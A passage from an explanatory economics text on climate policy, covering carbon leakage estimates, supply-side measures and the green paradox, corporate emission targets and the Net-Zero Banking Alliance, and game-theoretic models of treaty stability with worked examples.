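Other recent work points to some relocation. *Exporting carbon emissions?* (Kundu and Ruenzi, 2024) used satellite data on cement and steel plants and found that firms with plants in the EU emitted more at their plants outside it. Wang (2025) found that European industries bought more carbon-intensive inputs from emerging economies after carbon policy tightened, though the effect peaked after two years and then faded. Chen and colleagues pooled the studies they judged reliable and found no statistically significant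 effect of emissions trading on goods trade, but a clear effect on where firms invest. Colmer and colleagues' data end in 2012, which may be too early to show much relocation, since a steelworks lasts for decades.

Free permits also limit what studies of the early years can show. Governments gave industry most of its permits free so that firms would not leave. According to Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026), free permits have covered more than 90% of the EU's industrial emissions. Industry's emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector, where most firms had to buy permits. The Centre for European Reform (2026) notes that the EU is phasing out industry's free permits between 2026 and 2034 and expects the carbon price to rise. The early studies therefore show that a modest carbon price with generous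 protection drove out little industry, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of a high price that firms pay in full.

### Larger price differences and smaller countries

Because carbon prices were low for so long, Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, used energy prices instead, which vary much more because of taxes. In their data on 38 countries and 21 sectors from 2005 to 2015, when energy became 10% more expensive in a sector, its emissions fell by about 5% and the CO2 embodied in its exports by about 3%. The CO2 embodied in imports hardly changed.

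To estimate a leakage rate from these results, they assumed that foreign buyers replace every tonne of lost exports with a tonne emitted elsewhere. The United States emitted about 2,770 million tonnes a year in the sectors they studied, including 259 million from making exports. A 10% rise in energy prices would cut emissions by about 145 million tonnes, reduce the CO2 in exports by about 8 million and raise the CO2 in imports by between 1 and 2 million. Emissions elsewhere would therefore rise by about 10 million tonnes, a leakage rate of 7%. The same calculation gives higher rates for countries that export a larger share of what they make.

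| Country | CO2 in exports, as a share of emissions | Estimated leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9% | 7% |
| India | 20% | 13% |
| China | 22% | 14% |
| EU-15 (western members, including the UK) | 22% | 15% |
| Germany | 34% | 22% |
| Belgium | 52% | 35% |
| Norway | 63% | 42% |

The average leakage rate across all the countries is 25%. Germany's rate is higher than that of the EU-15 as a bloc, partly because some of what leaks out of Germany goes to its neighbours, and this no longer counts as leakage when they act together. These figures leave out the fuel-price channel, which Misch and Wingender say would raise them, and the spread of cleaner technology, which would lower them.

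Two later OECD papers measured carbon policy more directly. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* (Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues, 2024) covers cement and steel plants in 140 countries. Raising the carbon price by $1 a tonne cut a plant's emissions by 1.3% on average, and leakage through trade offset about 13% of the cuts. The working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (2025) covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate across pairs of country and sector is about 3%, but the average is 14% because rates are far higher in a few cases, such as basic metals and small open economies. Carbon taxes and permit markets caused more leakage than other policies. Subsidies for clean technology tended to lower the carbon content of imports.

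### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. A simulation of the whole world economy can include the fall in fuel prices, but a comparison of regulated and unregulated firms cannot, because cheaper oil reaches both groups. Studies of past policy will therefore tend to find less leakage than the models, even if the models are right. OECD Ecoscope's *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024) attributes the small effects in earlier studies to low carbon prices and free permits.

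The models' results depend on how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign versions of a product, which modellers usually estimate from past trade. Many models also assume that capital cannot move between countries, which excludes the kind of leakage with the strongest after-the-fact evidence. Chen and colleagues found that models covering the whole economy gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models, which often cover a single energy source or heavy industry.

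Leakage differs between sectors because some products are easier to trade than others. Electricity crosses state lines easily, so when California and a group of north-eastern American states capped emissions from power, plants in neighbouring states could sell more into the capped markets. In one simulation, California's leakage was 45%. Steel and aluminium cost more to move but are traded worldwide. Haircuts and hospital care are hardly traded, so carbon prices can't drive them abroad.

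For a large economy, or a group as large as the EU, most estimates of leakage are between 5% and 30%. Leakage of that size makes acting alone more expensive, but global emissions still fall by at least two thirds of the cut. In the ten-country example, even with 20% leakage, most of the loss from acting alone comes from paying for cuts whose benefits go abroad. For a small country like Denmark or Belgium, leakage can be a large part of the problem.

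### Leaving fuel in the ground

The policies discussed so far limit the burning of fuel. A country with oil, gas or coal could limit extraction instead, but this leaks too, through a rise in the world price rather than a fall. If one producer leaves a barrel of oil in the ground, the price rises slightly. Buyers then use a little less and other producers pump a little more, until the two changes add up to the missing barrel.

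When a small producer pumps one barrel of oil less, the share that other producers replace depends on how strongly producers and buyers respond to price. Suppose that a 1% rise in price makes other producers pump s% more and buyers use d% less. The other producers then replace a share s/(s + d) of the barrel. If s is 0.2 and d is 0.4, a third of the cut leaks. If a small country instead uses one barrel less, the leakage rate is d/(s + d), or two thirds. The two rates add up to 100%, so production cuts leak least where cuts in use leak most. A country that both produces and uses one barrel less leaves the world price unchanged, so nothing leaks through the oil market, but it loses the profit on the barrel in addition to paying for abatement.

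In "Buy Coal!" (2012), the economist Bård Harstad proposed a way to stop this leakage. A coalition that wants to limit warming should buy foreign deposits and leave them unused, starting with those that are barely worth mining. If coal sells for $60 a tonne and a mine's costs are $57, the owner makes only $3 a tonne and should sell the mining rights for little more than that. Burning this coal would do as much harm as burning coal that costs $20 to dig up. Once the coalition owns these deposits, a somewhat higher coal price no longer opens new foreign mines, so the coalition can cut its own extraction without others replacing the lost coal. It needs no tax on consumption, so fuel costs the same everywhere and factories have no reason to move.

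In Harstad's model, a coalition that buys foreign deposits and leaves them unused achieves the efficient outcome even though many countries never join it. But the deposits lie in sovereign states, so a later government could take a mine back after its predecessor has spent the money, and no court could stop it. Owners also have a reason to threaten to open mines they would otherwise have left alone. Buyers face a free rider problem, since each would rather another paid. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of its Yasuní national park untouched if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half the expected revenue. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and the government approved drilling.

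Efforts to cut emissions can shift them to an earlier date as well as to other places. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called the shift over time the green paradox. Suppose an oil owner can earn a profit of $40 by selling a barrel today or $70 by selling it in ten years. At 5% interest, $40 grows to about $65 in ten years, so the owner waits. If governments now announce a future carbon tax that will take $10 of the later profit, waiting brings only $60, so the owner pumps today and the tax raises current emissions. Sinn's warning applies most to taxes that start low and rise faster than the rate of interest.

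The green paradox argument assumes that owners can speed up extraction and will eventually sell everything they have, but neither assumption is quite true. New wells and mines take years to open. Deposits that are expensive to exploit may never be worth opening once the tax takes effect, so the total burned falls even if some of it burns sooner. Coal is so plentiful that its owners gain little by holding it back for a better price, so they have few delayed sales to bring forward. The paradox is most plausible for cheap conventional oil, such as the Persian Gulf's, where profits per barrel are large and owners can choose when to sell.

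## Why do firms rarely cut emissions on their own?

A country that cuts its emissions at least avoids some climate damage itself, but a firm gets almost none of that benefit because its owners and workers are a tiny part of the population that warming harms. And if the firm raises its prices to pay for the cut, its customers can switch to a rival.

### A steel mill that cuts alone

Suppose a blast-furnace mill emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, which it makes for $550 and sells for $600. It could avoid all these emissions for $50 per tonne of CO2, which would add $100 to the cost of a tonne of steel, a sixth of the price. At the ten-country example's global social cost of $100 per tonne of CO2, the cut would prevent $200 of damage worldwide per tonne of steel, so it is worth making.

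The mill would still lose by making it. If the mill kept its price at $600, it would lose $50 on every tonne, and if it charged $700, buyers would buy the same steel elsewhere for $600. The table shows how the result changes with the circumstances, in dollars per tonne of steel.

| Situation | Price | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mill does nothing | 600 | 550 | 50 |
| It cuts alone | 600 | 650 | −50 |
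| It cuts alone and buyers pay $100 more | 700 | 650 | 50 |
| It cuts alone and saves $60 of energy | 600 | 590 | 10 |
| Every mill has to cut | 700 | 650 | 50 |

A car contains roughly a tonne of steel, so clean steel would add only about $100 to its price. But drivers can't see which kind of steel a car contains, and those who pay extra get no more of the climate benefit than anyone else. If only a tenth of the mill's buyers will pay the premium, the mill can afford to clean up only a tenth of its output.

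Energy savings offset part of the cost, but the mill in the table still earns $40 less than if it had done nothing. It gains from the cut only if the savings exceed $100, and then its owners would make the cut even if they didn't care about the climate.

If all mills have to cut emissions, they can raise the price to cover the cost and keep their profit per tonne. Sales fall by about 5% if each 1% rise in price reduces them by 0.3%, and by more if foreign mills escape the rule. So an industry that cares only about profit does slightly worse when every mill cuts than when none does. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma gain from joint restraint, but here nearly all the gain goes to people outside the industry.

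### Which firms ask for regulation

Some firms still ask governments for a rule that binds everyone. A few do so because their managers want to cut emissions but cannot afford to do it alone, and others because they expect the rule to hurt their rivals more.

Suppose the blast-furnace mill competes with one that melts scrap in an electric furnace and emits half a tonne of CO2 per tonne of steel. A carbon price of $50 adds $100 per tonne of steel to the blast-furnace mill's costs and $25 to the scrap mill's. In the textbook model of two firms that each choose how much to produce, the market price rises by a third of the combined increase, or about $42. The scrap mill therefore earns about $17 more on each tonne and sells more, while the blast-furnace mill earns about $58 less on each tonne and sells less. In this model, a firm gains from a rule that raises its rival's costs by more than twice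 as much as its own. If the two increases are closer than that, both firms lose and both have a reason to lobby against the rule.

Firms in the same industry have taken opposite sides on climate policy. When the US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2009 to cap emissions and let firms trade permits, the aluminium producer Alcoa supported it, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity supplier, opposed a state requirement for renewable power in 2004. It then found that the requirement was harder on its competitors' older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

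Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016) estimated in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* that American firms spent more than a billion dollars on climate lobbying between 2006 and 2009. They proposed that the cleanest and dirtiest firms spend the most because those firms have the most to gain or lose.

Some firms promise to become greener while lobbying against climate measures. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) lists ExxonMobil, Glencore and Stellantis among them. Firms can also use voluntary action as an argument against regulation. In the 1990s, the trade association of American electric utilities argued that its members' voluntary goals made rules unnecessary, according to *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026).

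### Do voluntary targets lower emissions?

Many companies have promised to cut anyway. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) examined 1,972 large companies in *Corporate net zero targets* and found that the number with a net zero commitment rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Net zero means cutting emissions as far as possible and removing as much CO2 from the air as the company still emits. The best-known voluntary programme is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which certifies company targets that are in line with the Paris Agreement.

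The SBTi announced in *330+ target-setting firms reduce emissions by a quarter in five years* that 338 companies with approved targets had cut their emissions by 25% since 2015. It is unclear how much of that cut the targets caused, because companies that were already cutting are more likely to set a target, and a company's emissions also fall when the local grid gets cleaner or when it sells a dirty plant. Measuring the targets' effect would require comparing these companies with similar ones that had no targets.

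Dietz and Hastreiter built such a test from 906 companies in high-emitting sectors, pairing those that adopted net zero targets with others of similar size, emissions, region and sector. Emissions fell somewhat more among the adopters two to three years later, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The adopters got better at some demanding tasks, such as planning for different climate scenarios, though the improvement often began the year before they announced their targets. Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025), in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, matched more than 700 companies and found no clear overall effect of SBTi targets, though a small group of early adopters improved after four or five years.

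Aldy and colleagues tracked emissions from 257 American steel, aluminium, cement, paper and oil-refining plants from 2011 to 2023. Because they measured each plant separately, a company's sale of a plant did not count as a cut. Emissions were 0.2% lower after a plant's owner had set a target, compared with plants whose owners never set one. The margin of error was about 7 percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. It also could not clearly detect an effect of California's carbon price.

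Other comparisons are more favourable. Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Green Pledges*, found that American companies that had publicly pledged to cut emissions were emitting about 14% less five years later than companies that had not. They do not claim that the pledges caused the difference. A pledge may only tell investors what the company already planned to do. Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, do claim that SBTi targets have a causal effect.

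A comparison of 3,113 listed companies by Schüder and colleagues suggests that those that joined the SBTi lowered their direct emissions. These companies also reported lower emissions from purchased electricity, but only under an accounting method that credits them for renewable power contracts and certificates. The improvement disappeared when Schüder and colleagues counted the average emissions of the local grid instead, and they found no improvement in emissions from suppliers and customers. The two methods can give very different results. According to Jones (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, NVIDIA and T-Mobile reported zero emissions from electricity in 2025 under the first method and substantial emissions under the second.

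Even if targets work for those who set them, the effect on the total may be small. Bolton and Kacperczyk, in *Firm Commitments*, found that companies cut further after committing, but that those willing to commit tended to have low emissions to begin with. (Bauer and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the United States, where large, high-emitting companies pledged most.)

### Missed and dropped targets

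An emissions target might bind a company if missing it had serious consequences. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined the outcomes of 1,041 companies' targets for 2020. About 61% of the companies met their targets, 9% failed, and 31% stopped mentioning the target without disclosing the result. Jiang and colleagues could work out the outcome for some of this last group from reported emissions, and 63% of those had missed their targets.

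Companies faced almost no penalty for missing their targets. Their share prices, environmental ratings and press coverage did not change significantly, although ratings and coverage had improved when they announced the targets. The press reported only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted theirs. Shares in two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell by 4% to 6% around the time of the articles. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a company does better to drop a target silently than to admit missing it.

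In Aldy and colleagues' database of the 3,000 largest listed American companies, 83% of those that had announced a target later revised one before it fell due. Of the revisions, 42% weakened the target and 15% strengthened it. PepsiCo moved its net zero date from 2040 to 2050. TotalEnergies said it would not go ahead with its net zero plan because government policies were too weak to support it.

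More firms are likely to miss their targets. Jones reports that 58% of S&P 500 companies (large American firms) with a target for their direct emissions emitted at least as much in 2025 as in 2021. When pollsters asked sustainability executives what might lead their companies to delay or change a target, 55% named cost or competing uses of capital, the most common answer.

### What investors and reputation can do

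Bauer and colleagues argue that investors reward companies for pledging to cut emissions. The 7,166 pledges they studied from 2005 to 2023 raised share prices by an average of 0.14% to 0.34%. Investors reacted to ambitious pledges and those with investment plans, but ignored vague ones. The reaction was strongest in high-emitting industries, which also cut emissions the most afterwards. Jiang and colleagues, however, found no significant share-price response when companies announced their 2020 targets.

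Even the larger figure would not pay for the steel mill's cut. For a steelmaker worth $5 billion, a 0.34% rise is a one-off gain of $17 million. If the company makes 5 million tonnes a year, the cut costs $500 million every year.

Concern for reputation is more effective at getting firms to cut emissions when emissions are a small part of their business. Microsoft charges its own departments $15 per tonne of CO2 and $100 for air travel, which a software company can easily afford. Companies in health care, finance, property and information technology met their 2020 targets most often, while materials and energy companies met theirs least often. Aldy and colleagues add that many firms set their internal carbon price at the level of a tax or permit price they already face, so some restraint that looks voluntary is really compliance with those policies.

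Investors can also join together to pressure companies. Hastreiter (2024), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, studied Climate Action 100+, the largest investor coalition on climate. The companies the coalition singled out set more ambitious targets but did not cut their emissions more than others.

Acharya, Engle and Wang (2025) make a more hopeful argument in *Strategic Commitments to Decarbonize*. In their model, large firms and investors can profit from committing early to decarbonize, because their commitments encourage others to develop and adopt clean technology, which lowers the cost for everyone.

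### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks face a problem like the steel mill's. If one bank refuses to finance a coal mine, another can make the loan and earn the interest, and the mine opens anyway. A joint promise by many banks might avoid this.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative. Its members pledged to align their lending and investment with net zero emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members holding more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

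US Republican officials attacked this and similar groups. The House Judiciary Committee investigated the climate finance alliances in 2023–24 and called them a "cartel". Texas attorney general Ken Paxton warned that banks could lose their state contracts if they were members. He dropped investigations of banks that left, as Banking Dive reported.

The big American banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and JPMorgan Chase, left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024 and January 2025, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Canadian banks followed, and later HSBC, Barclays and UBS. In August 2025 the alliance proposed replacing membership with published guidance, and on 3 October the remaining members voted to close it. Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reports that the alliance's guidance on setting targets will stay public.

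The timing suggests political pressure, but the big American banks gave no explicit reason for leaving. When BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left a sister alliance in January 2025, it told clients that membership had brought "legal inquiries from various public officials" (Fortune, *BlackRock leaves climate group amid Wall Street exodus*, 2025).

The alliance may not have restrained its members much. Bauer and colleagues cite research finding that the loans of banks with net zero commitments became less carbon-intensive, but these banks neither lent less to polluting industries nor financed more renewable projects. In October 2025 the TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises* reported that no bank it had assessed had committed to end all business dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity.

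### Why competition law makes joint restraint risky

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids rivals to agree on prices or output. If all the steel mills agreed to cut their emissions and add $100 to the price, their customers would pay the same as they would to a cartel, and a good motive is generally no defence. The legal risk is greatest for agreements to produce less coal or oil, because a smaller supply raises the price and can make the producers richer. A government can impose the same limits by law without breaking competition rules.

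Eleven Republican-led states used this reasoning when they sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. They allege that the firms bought large stakes in coal companies and used those stakes, along with their membership of climate alliances, to press for lower output. According to Inside Climate News, the states claim this produced "cartel-level revenues and profits". The case survived a ruling on 1 August 2025, and Perera (2026), in *Red State AGs Fight Bid To Trim Suit Against BlackRock*, reported that the parties were still arguing over its scope in April 2026.

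A lawsuit can deter joint action long before a court decides it. Munich Re quit a similar alliance of insurers in 2023, citing "material antitrust risks". After the August ruling, the law firm Morgan Lewis advised companies in *Antitrust Scrutiny of ESG Initiatives by State Attorneys General Heats Up* (2025) to make sure their public climate statements reflect a strategy of their own. Acting alone is therefore the legally safest way for a company to cut its emissions, but it also puts the company at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

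Some joint restraint is lawful. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save more on electricity than they paid in higher prices. Steel buyers would not save money from cleaner furnaces, so an agreement among steelmakers to install them would be harder to defend on those grounds.

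## Why do voluntary climate treaties end up small or weak?

Governments are allowed to agree openly on emissions cuts and share the cost, which competition law makes risky for steelmakers. But no authority can force a state to keep its commitments, so a climate treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that states join and obey it out of their own interest. In the simplest models, only two or three countries would stay in a treaty that requires deep cuts.

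### How many of the ten would join

In the standard model, each country first decides whether to join the treaty. The members then choose the cuts that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider chooses the cut that maximizes its own.

The test of whether such a treaty will last comes from the study of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) considers a group of firms that hold back output to raise the price, while the rest of the industry sells as much as it likes at that price. The outsiders earn more than the members. George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers, which firms encourage but prefer not to join. A cartel can still survive, because a firm that leaves lowers the price at which it sells. A cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would earn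 more by joining (external stability). In the paper's worked example, the only stable cartel has three firms, no matter how many more are in the industry.

The same test works for the ten identical countries, each of which bears $10 of damage from every tonne and pays q²/2 million dollars to cut q million tonnes. If k of them join, a member counts the damage to all k members, which is $10k a tonne, and so cuts 10k million tonnes. Each outsider still cuts 10 million. World cuts, in millions of tonnes, are

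k × 10k + (10 − k) × 10 = 10k² − 10k + 100

Every country gains $10 from each of those tonnes. A member pays 50k² for its own cut and is left with

50k² − 100k + 1,000

An outsider pays only 50 and is left with 100k² − 100k + 950. A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a treaty of k − 1 countries, so it would earn

100(k − 1)² − 100(k − 1) + 950

Staying is at least as good as leaving if k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. This holds for treaties of up to three members and fails for larger ones. The payoffs below are in millions of dollars a year.

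| Members | Each member cuts | World cuts | A member earns | It would earn by leaving | An outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | – | – | 950 |
| 2 | 20 | 120 | 1,000 | 950 | 1,150 |
| **3** | **30** | **160** | **1,150** | **1,150** | **1,550** |
| 4 | 40 | 220 | 1,400 | 1,550 | 2,150 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,950 |
| 8 | 80 | 660 | 3,400 | 5,150 | 6,550 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 8,150 | – |

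(With three members, each is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving. The usual convention is that an indifferent country joins.)

A country that leaves a treaty with k members saves $50(k² − 1) million on its own cuts and loses $200(k − 1) million because the world cuts less. The saving grows with the square of the treaty's size and the loss only in proportion to it, so leaving is profitable once the treaty is large enough. If one country quits the full ten-member treaty, it saves $4,950 million and loses $1,800 million. The loss comes from a fall of 180 million tonnes in world cuts. Half of that fall is the country's own, and half comes from the other nine each reducing their cuts from 100 million tonnes to 90 million.

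The treaty of three raises world cuts from 100 million tonnes to 160 million, when 1,000 million would be best, and delivers about 12% of the possible gain. The result is worse with more countries. If the same world were split into a hundred equal countries, each bearing $1 of damage per tonne, three would still join, but they would raise world cuts only from 10 million tonnes to 10.6 million.

### How general is the number three?

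*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) found that profitable and stable treaties exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. Later work has mostly confirmed these findings. A survey of the field in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without extra incentives, studies typically find treaties of two or three members.

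The exact number of members depends on how fast the cost of cutting rises. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, show that the cost curve in the ten-country example gives three members, whatever the damage per tonne. Steeper curves give two members, and only very flat ones give more than three. In the example, doubling a country's cut doubles the cost of its last tonne. If doubling the cut raised that cost by 41%, their formula would still give three members. An increase of only 7% would give five.

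Treaties can be large in another version of the model, where each country makes either its full cut or none. Suppose each of the ten countries can avoid one tonne of emissions, and each tonne avoided spares every country $10 of damage.

- If avoiding the tonne costs $35, four countries join. Together they gain $40 from each tonne, so cutting is worth it to them. If one left, the other three would gain only $30 a tonne and would stop cutting, so the deserter would lose too.
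- If it costs $85, nine countries have to join before cutting is worth it to the group, and nine do.

The treaty of nine gains the world $135, out of the $150 that full cooperation would bring in the expensive case. The treaty of four gains $260, out of a possible $650 in the cheap case. Barrett's paradox is that many countries sign when there is little to gain from cooperating, and few sign when there is a lot. Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, explains that a treaty of this kind survives only if the loss of any one member would make it collapse, so it is always about as small as it can be while still being worth having.

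Kolstad also assumed that countries care somewhat about fairness and the welfare of others. In the model, this made stable treaties smaller, although countries outside them sometimes cut emissions more.

Karp and Sakamoto argue that the paradox does not always hold. In the ten-country example, three countries join whether the gains are large or small, and in other versions membership rises and falls as the gains grow. They also point out that countries have concluded about 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements since 1800, some of which drew many members and worked. But high membership alone is weak evidence against the theory, because a treaty can attract every country if it requires only what they would have done anyway.

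### When members move first

In the ten-country example, the result is the same whether the members announce their cuts before the outsiders or at the same time, because each outsider cuts 10 million tonnes whatever the members do. The order matters if each tonne emitted does less damage as total cuts grow. Outsiders then cut less when the members cut more, as in Hoel's two-country model, and members that move first can take this into account.

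Suppose ten countries emit 11 million tonnes each. Every country gains $110 from the first tonne cut anywhere, and this gain per tonne falls by $1 with each million tonnes cut, so the last of the 110 million is worth almost nothing. Costs are as before. Even without a treaty, each country cuts 10 of its 11 million tonnes. If members and outsiders choose their cuts at the same time, no treaty holds, even between two countries. If members choose their cuts before outsiders do, six of the ten countries join.

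The members hold back because they know that the four outsiders will offset four fifths of any extra cut. In a treaty of up to five countries, members hold back so much that they cut less than outsiders do, which leaves members better off. With six members, outsiders are better off, so nobody else joins. But this treaty of six raises world cuts only from 100 million tonnes to 101 million. Its members earn $5,951 million each, compared with $5,950 million without any treaty and $5,990 million under full cooperation.

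Barrett's 1994 simulations, which gave the members the first move, produced stable treaties of any size from two countries to all of them. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, noted that these simulations allowed countries to cut more than they emit. In the example just given, seven members would each want to cut 11.8 million tonnes, though each emits only 11 million. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, kept emissions positive and found only one stable treaty size, which was two, three or four members. That size is close to the one that leaves members worst off. Larger stable treaties reappeared when Rubio and Ulph let countries cut their emissions to zero but no further.

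In *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza explain much of the disagreement by letting each country choose its production and its clean-up effort separately. Large treaties appear in two situations: either cutting emissions is so cheap that countries would do nearly all of it without a treaty, or damage is so high that the members would need net emissions below zero, which the paper rules out. If Bilal and Känzig are right about damages, the United States and the EU are close to the first situation, since they would cut about 85% in their own interest, so a treaty between them might be easy to sign but add little.

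### What the others do after a country leaves

A country considering leaving a treaty has to guess how the remaining members will react. The models above assume that they stay together and adjust their cuts. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed instead that the remaining members would stop cooperating, and found that a treaty including every country could hold.

Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, used the core, a concept from the branch of game theory that studies what groups can achieve by acting together. An agreement is in the core if no country or group of countries could do better by breaking away. What a breakaway group could get depends on what the other countries do, and Chander and Tulkens assumed that they would stop cooperating and each act alone.

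In the ten-country example, a country that leaves the full treaty then earns $950 million instead of $5,000 million, so it stays. If nine countries left together, each would earn $4,150 million, and smaller groups would earn less. No country or group gains by leaving, so the full treaty is in the core. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, compared this result with the small-treaty one and traced the disagreement to the two notions of stability.

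If one country leaves the treaty, the other nine might not carry out a threat to tear it up. They earn $4,150 million each a year if they carry on and $950 million each if they disband. Disbanding therefore costs each of them $3,200 million a year, and it makes sense only if it brings the deserter back, which would be worth an extra $850 million a year to each. They would need nearly four years of that gain to recover the loss from a one-year breakdown.

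Chander and Tulkens (2005), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, defend the threat that a coalition will break apart if a country leaves. They argue that it would be irrational for the others to tolerate the loss of an important country, and that the usual stability test legitimises free riding. They concede that the others might rationally tolerate the exit of a country that matters little. Barrett did not consider the threat credible. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, replied with a model in which the remaining members do have reason to break apart. In this model, groups can merge and split freely and care only about the final outcome.

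Farsighted models generally fall between these two positions. A farsighted country considers what the treaty will look like once everyone has finished reacting. According to Grabisch and colleagues, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis presented this as a middle way between optimistically expecting no one else to leave and pessimistically expecting total collapse.

Among the ten countries, a treaty of four shrinks to three because each member earns $1,400 million by staying and $1,550 million by leaving. A treaty of five holds together because each member knows that if it left, the remaining four would shrink to three. It would then earn $1,550 million instead of the $1,750 million it earns by staying. By the same reasoning, treaties of six and seven shrink to five, a treaty of eight holds together, and treaties of nine and ten shrink to eight.

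| If one of ten members leaves, the others | The deserter earns ($ million) | Largest treaty that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stay together | 8,150 | 3 |
| Leave too, until the rest have reason to stay | 6,550 | 8 |
| All act alone | 950 | 10 |

A treaty of eight would cut world emissions by 660 million tonnes, four times as much as the treaty of three. It depends on every government working out the same chain of departures and trusting that the others have done so. It also leaves open which two countries stay out. Those two earn nearly twice as much as the members, so all ten would want to be one of them, which makes joining something like a game of chicken.

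### Unequal countries and side payments

Countries differ in how much warming hurts them and in what cuts would cost, but these differences alone do not seem to make treaties larger. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, modeled countries with different sensitivities to pollution and found that stable treaties, when they exist at all, stay very small. Differences could even break up a treaty that would have held among identical countries. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013), reviewed by Grabisch and colleagues, did find large stable treaties among unequal countries, but only when these included countries that suffer little and contribute little to the total cut.

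In Kolstad's model, a country's size does not affect its incentive to join a treaty, but a treaty among large countries cuts emissions more than one among small countries. A treaty with only three members could therefore achieve a lot if they were China, the United States and India, which produce about half of world emissions.

The obvious remedy for differences is for countries that suffer most to pay the others to join. Chander and Tulkens give a formula for the payments. If Cᵢ is country i's extra abatement cost under the treaty and sᵢ is its share of the world's damage from one more tonne, it receives

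Tᵢ = Cᵢ − sᵢ × (total extra cost of all countries)

and pays if the result is negative. Each country thus gets its own costs back and bears a share of the total bill equal to its share of the damage. In the example below, three countries have the same cost curve as the ten but bear $50, $40 and $10 of the $100 of damage from each tonne. Money is in millions of dollars a year.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
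| Damage borne per tonne | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| Cut alone (million tonnes) | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Cut under the treaty (million tonnes) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Extra abatement cost | 3,750 | 4,200 | 4,950 |
| Benefit from the extra cuts | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Side payment | pays 2,700 | pays 960 | receives 3,660 |
| Net gain | 3,550 | 2,840 | 710 |

Without a payment, C would lose $2,950 million by joining the treaty. With the payment set by the formula, it would gain $710 million. But C would gain $900 million by staying out if A and B kept cutting together, so the formula keeps C in only if its exit would end the treaty. Otherwise A and B have to pay C more, and they can afford to. If each country could leave while the other two continued, A would gain $2,500 million by leaving, B $2,400 million and C $900 million. These gains total $5,800 million, less than the $7,100 million the treaty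 creates to share.

With more countries, the full treaty does not earn enough to keep every member. A treaty among all ten earns $50,000 million, but each member could earn $8,150 million by leaving if the other nine stayed together. Keeping all ten would therefore take $81,500 million, and side payments only redistribute the $50,000 million.

Carraro and Siniscalco found that self-financed payments can still enlarge a treaty if some members commit themselves not to leave. If the three members in the ten-country example did so, they could pay other countries enough to match what those countries would earn outside. The three would do best to bring in two more, which would raise world cuts from 160 million to 300 million tonnes and each committed country's payoff from $1,150 million to about $1,480 million. If five countries were committed, they could afford to bring in the other five. But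 it is difficult for a sovereign state to make a credible promise never to leave.

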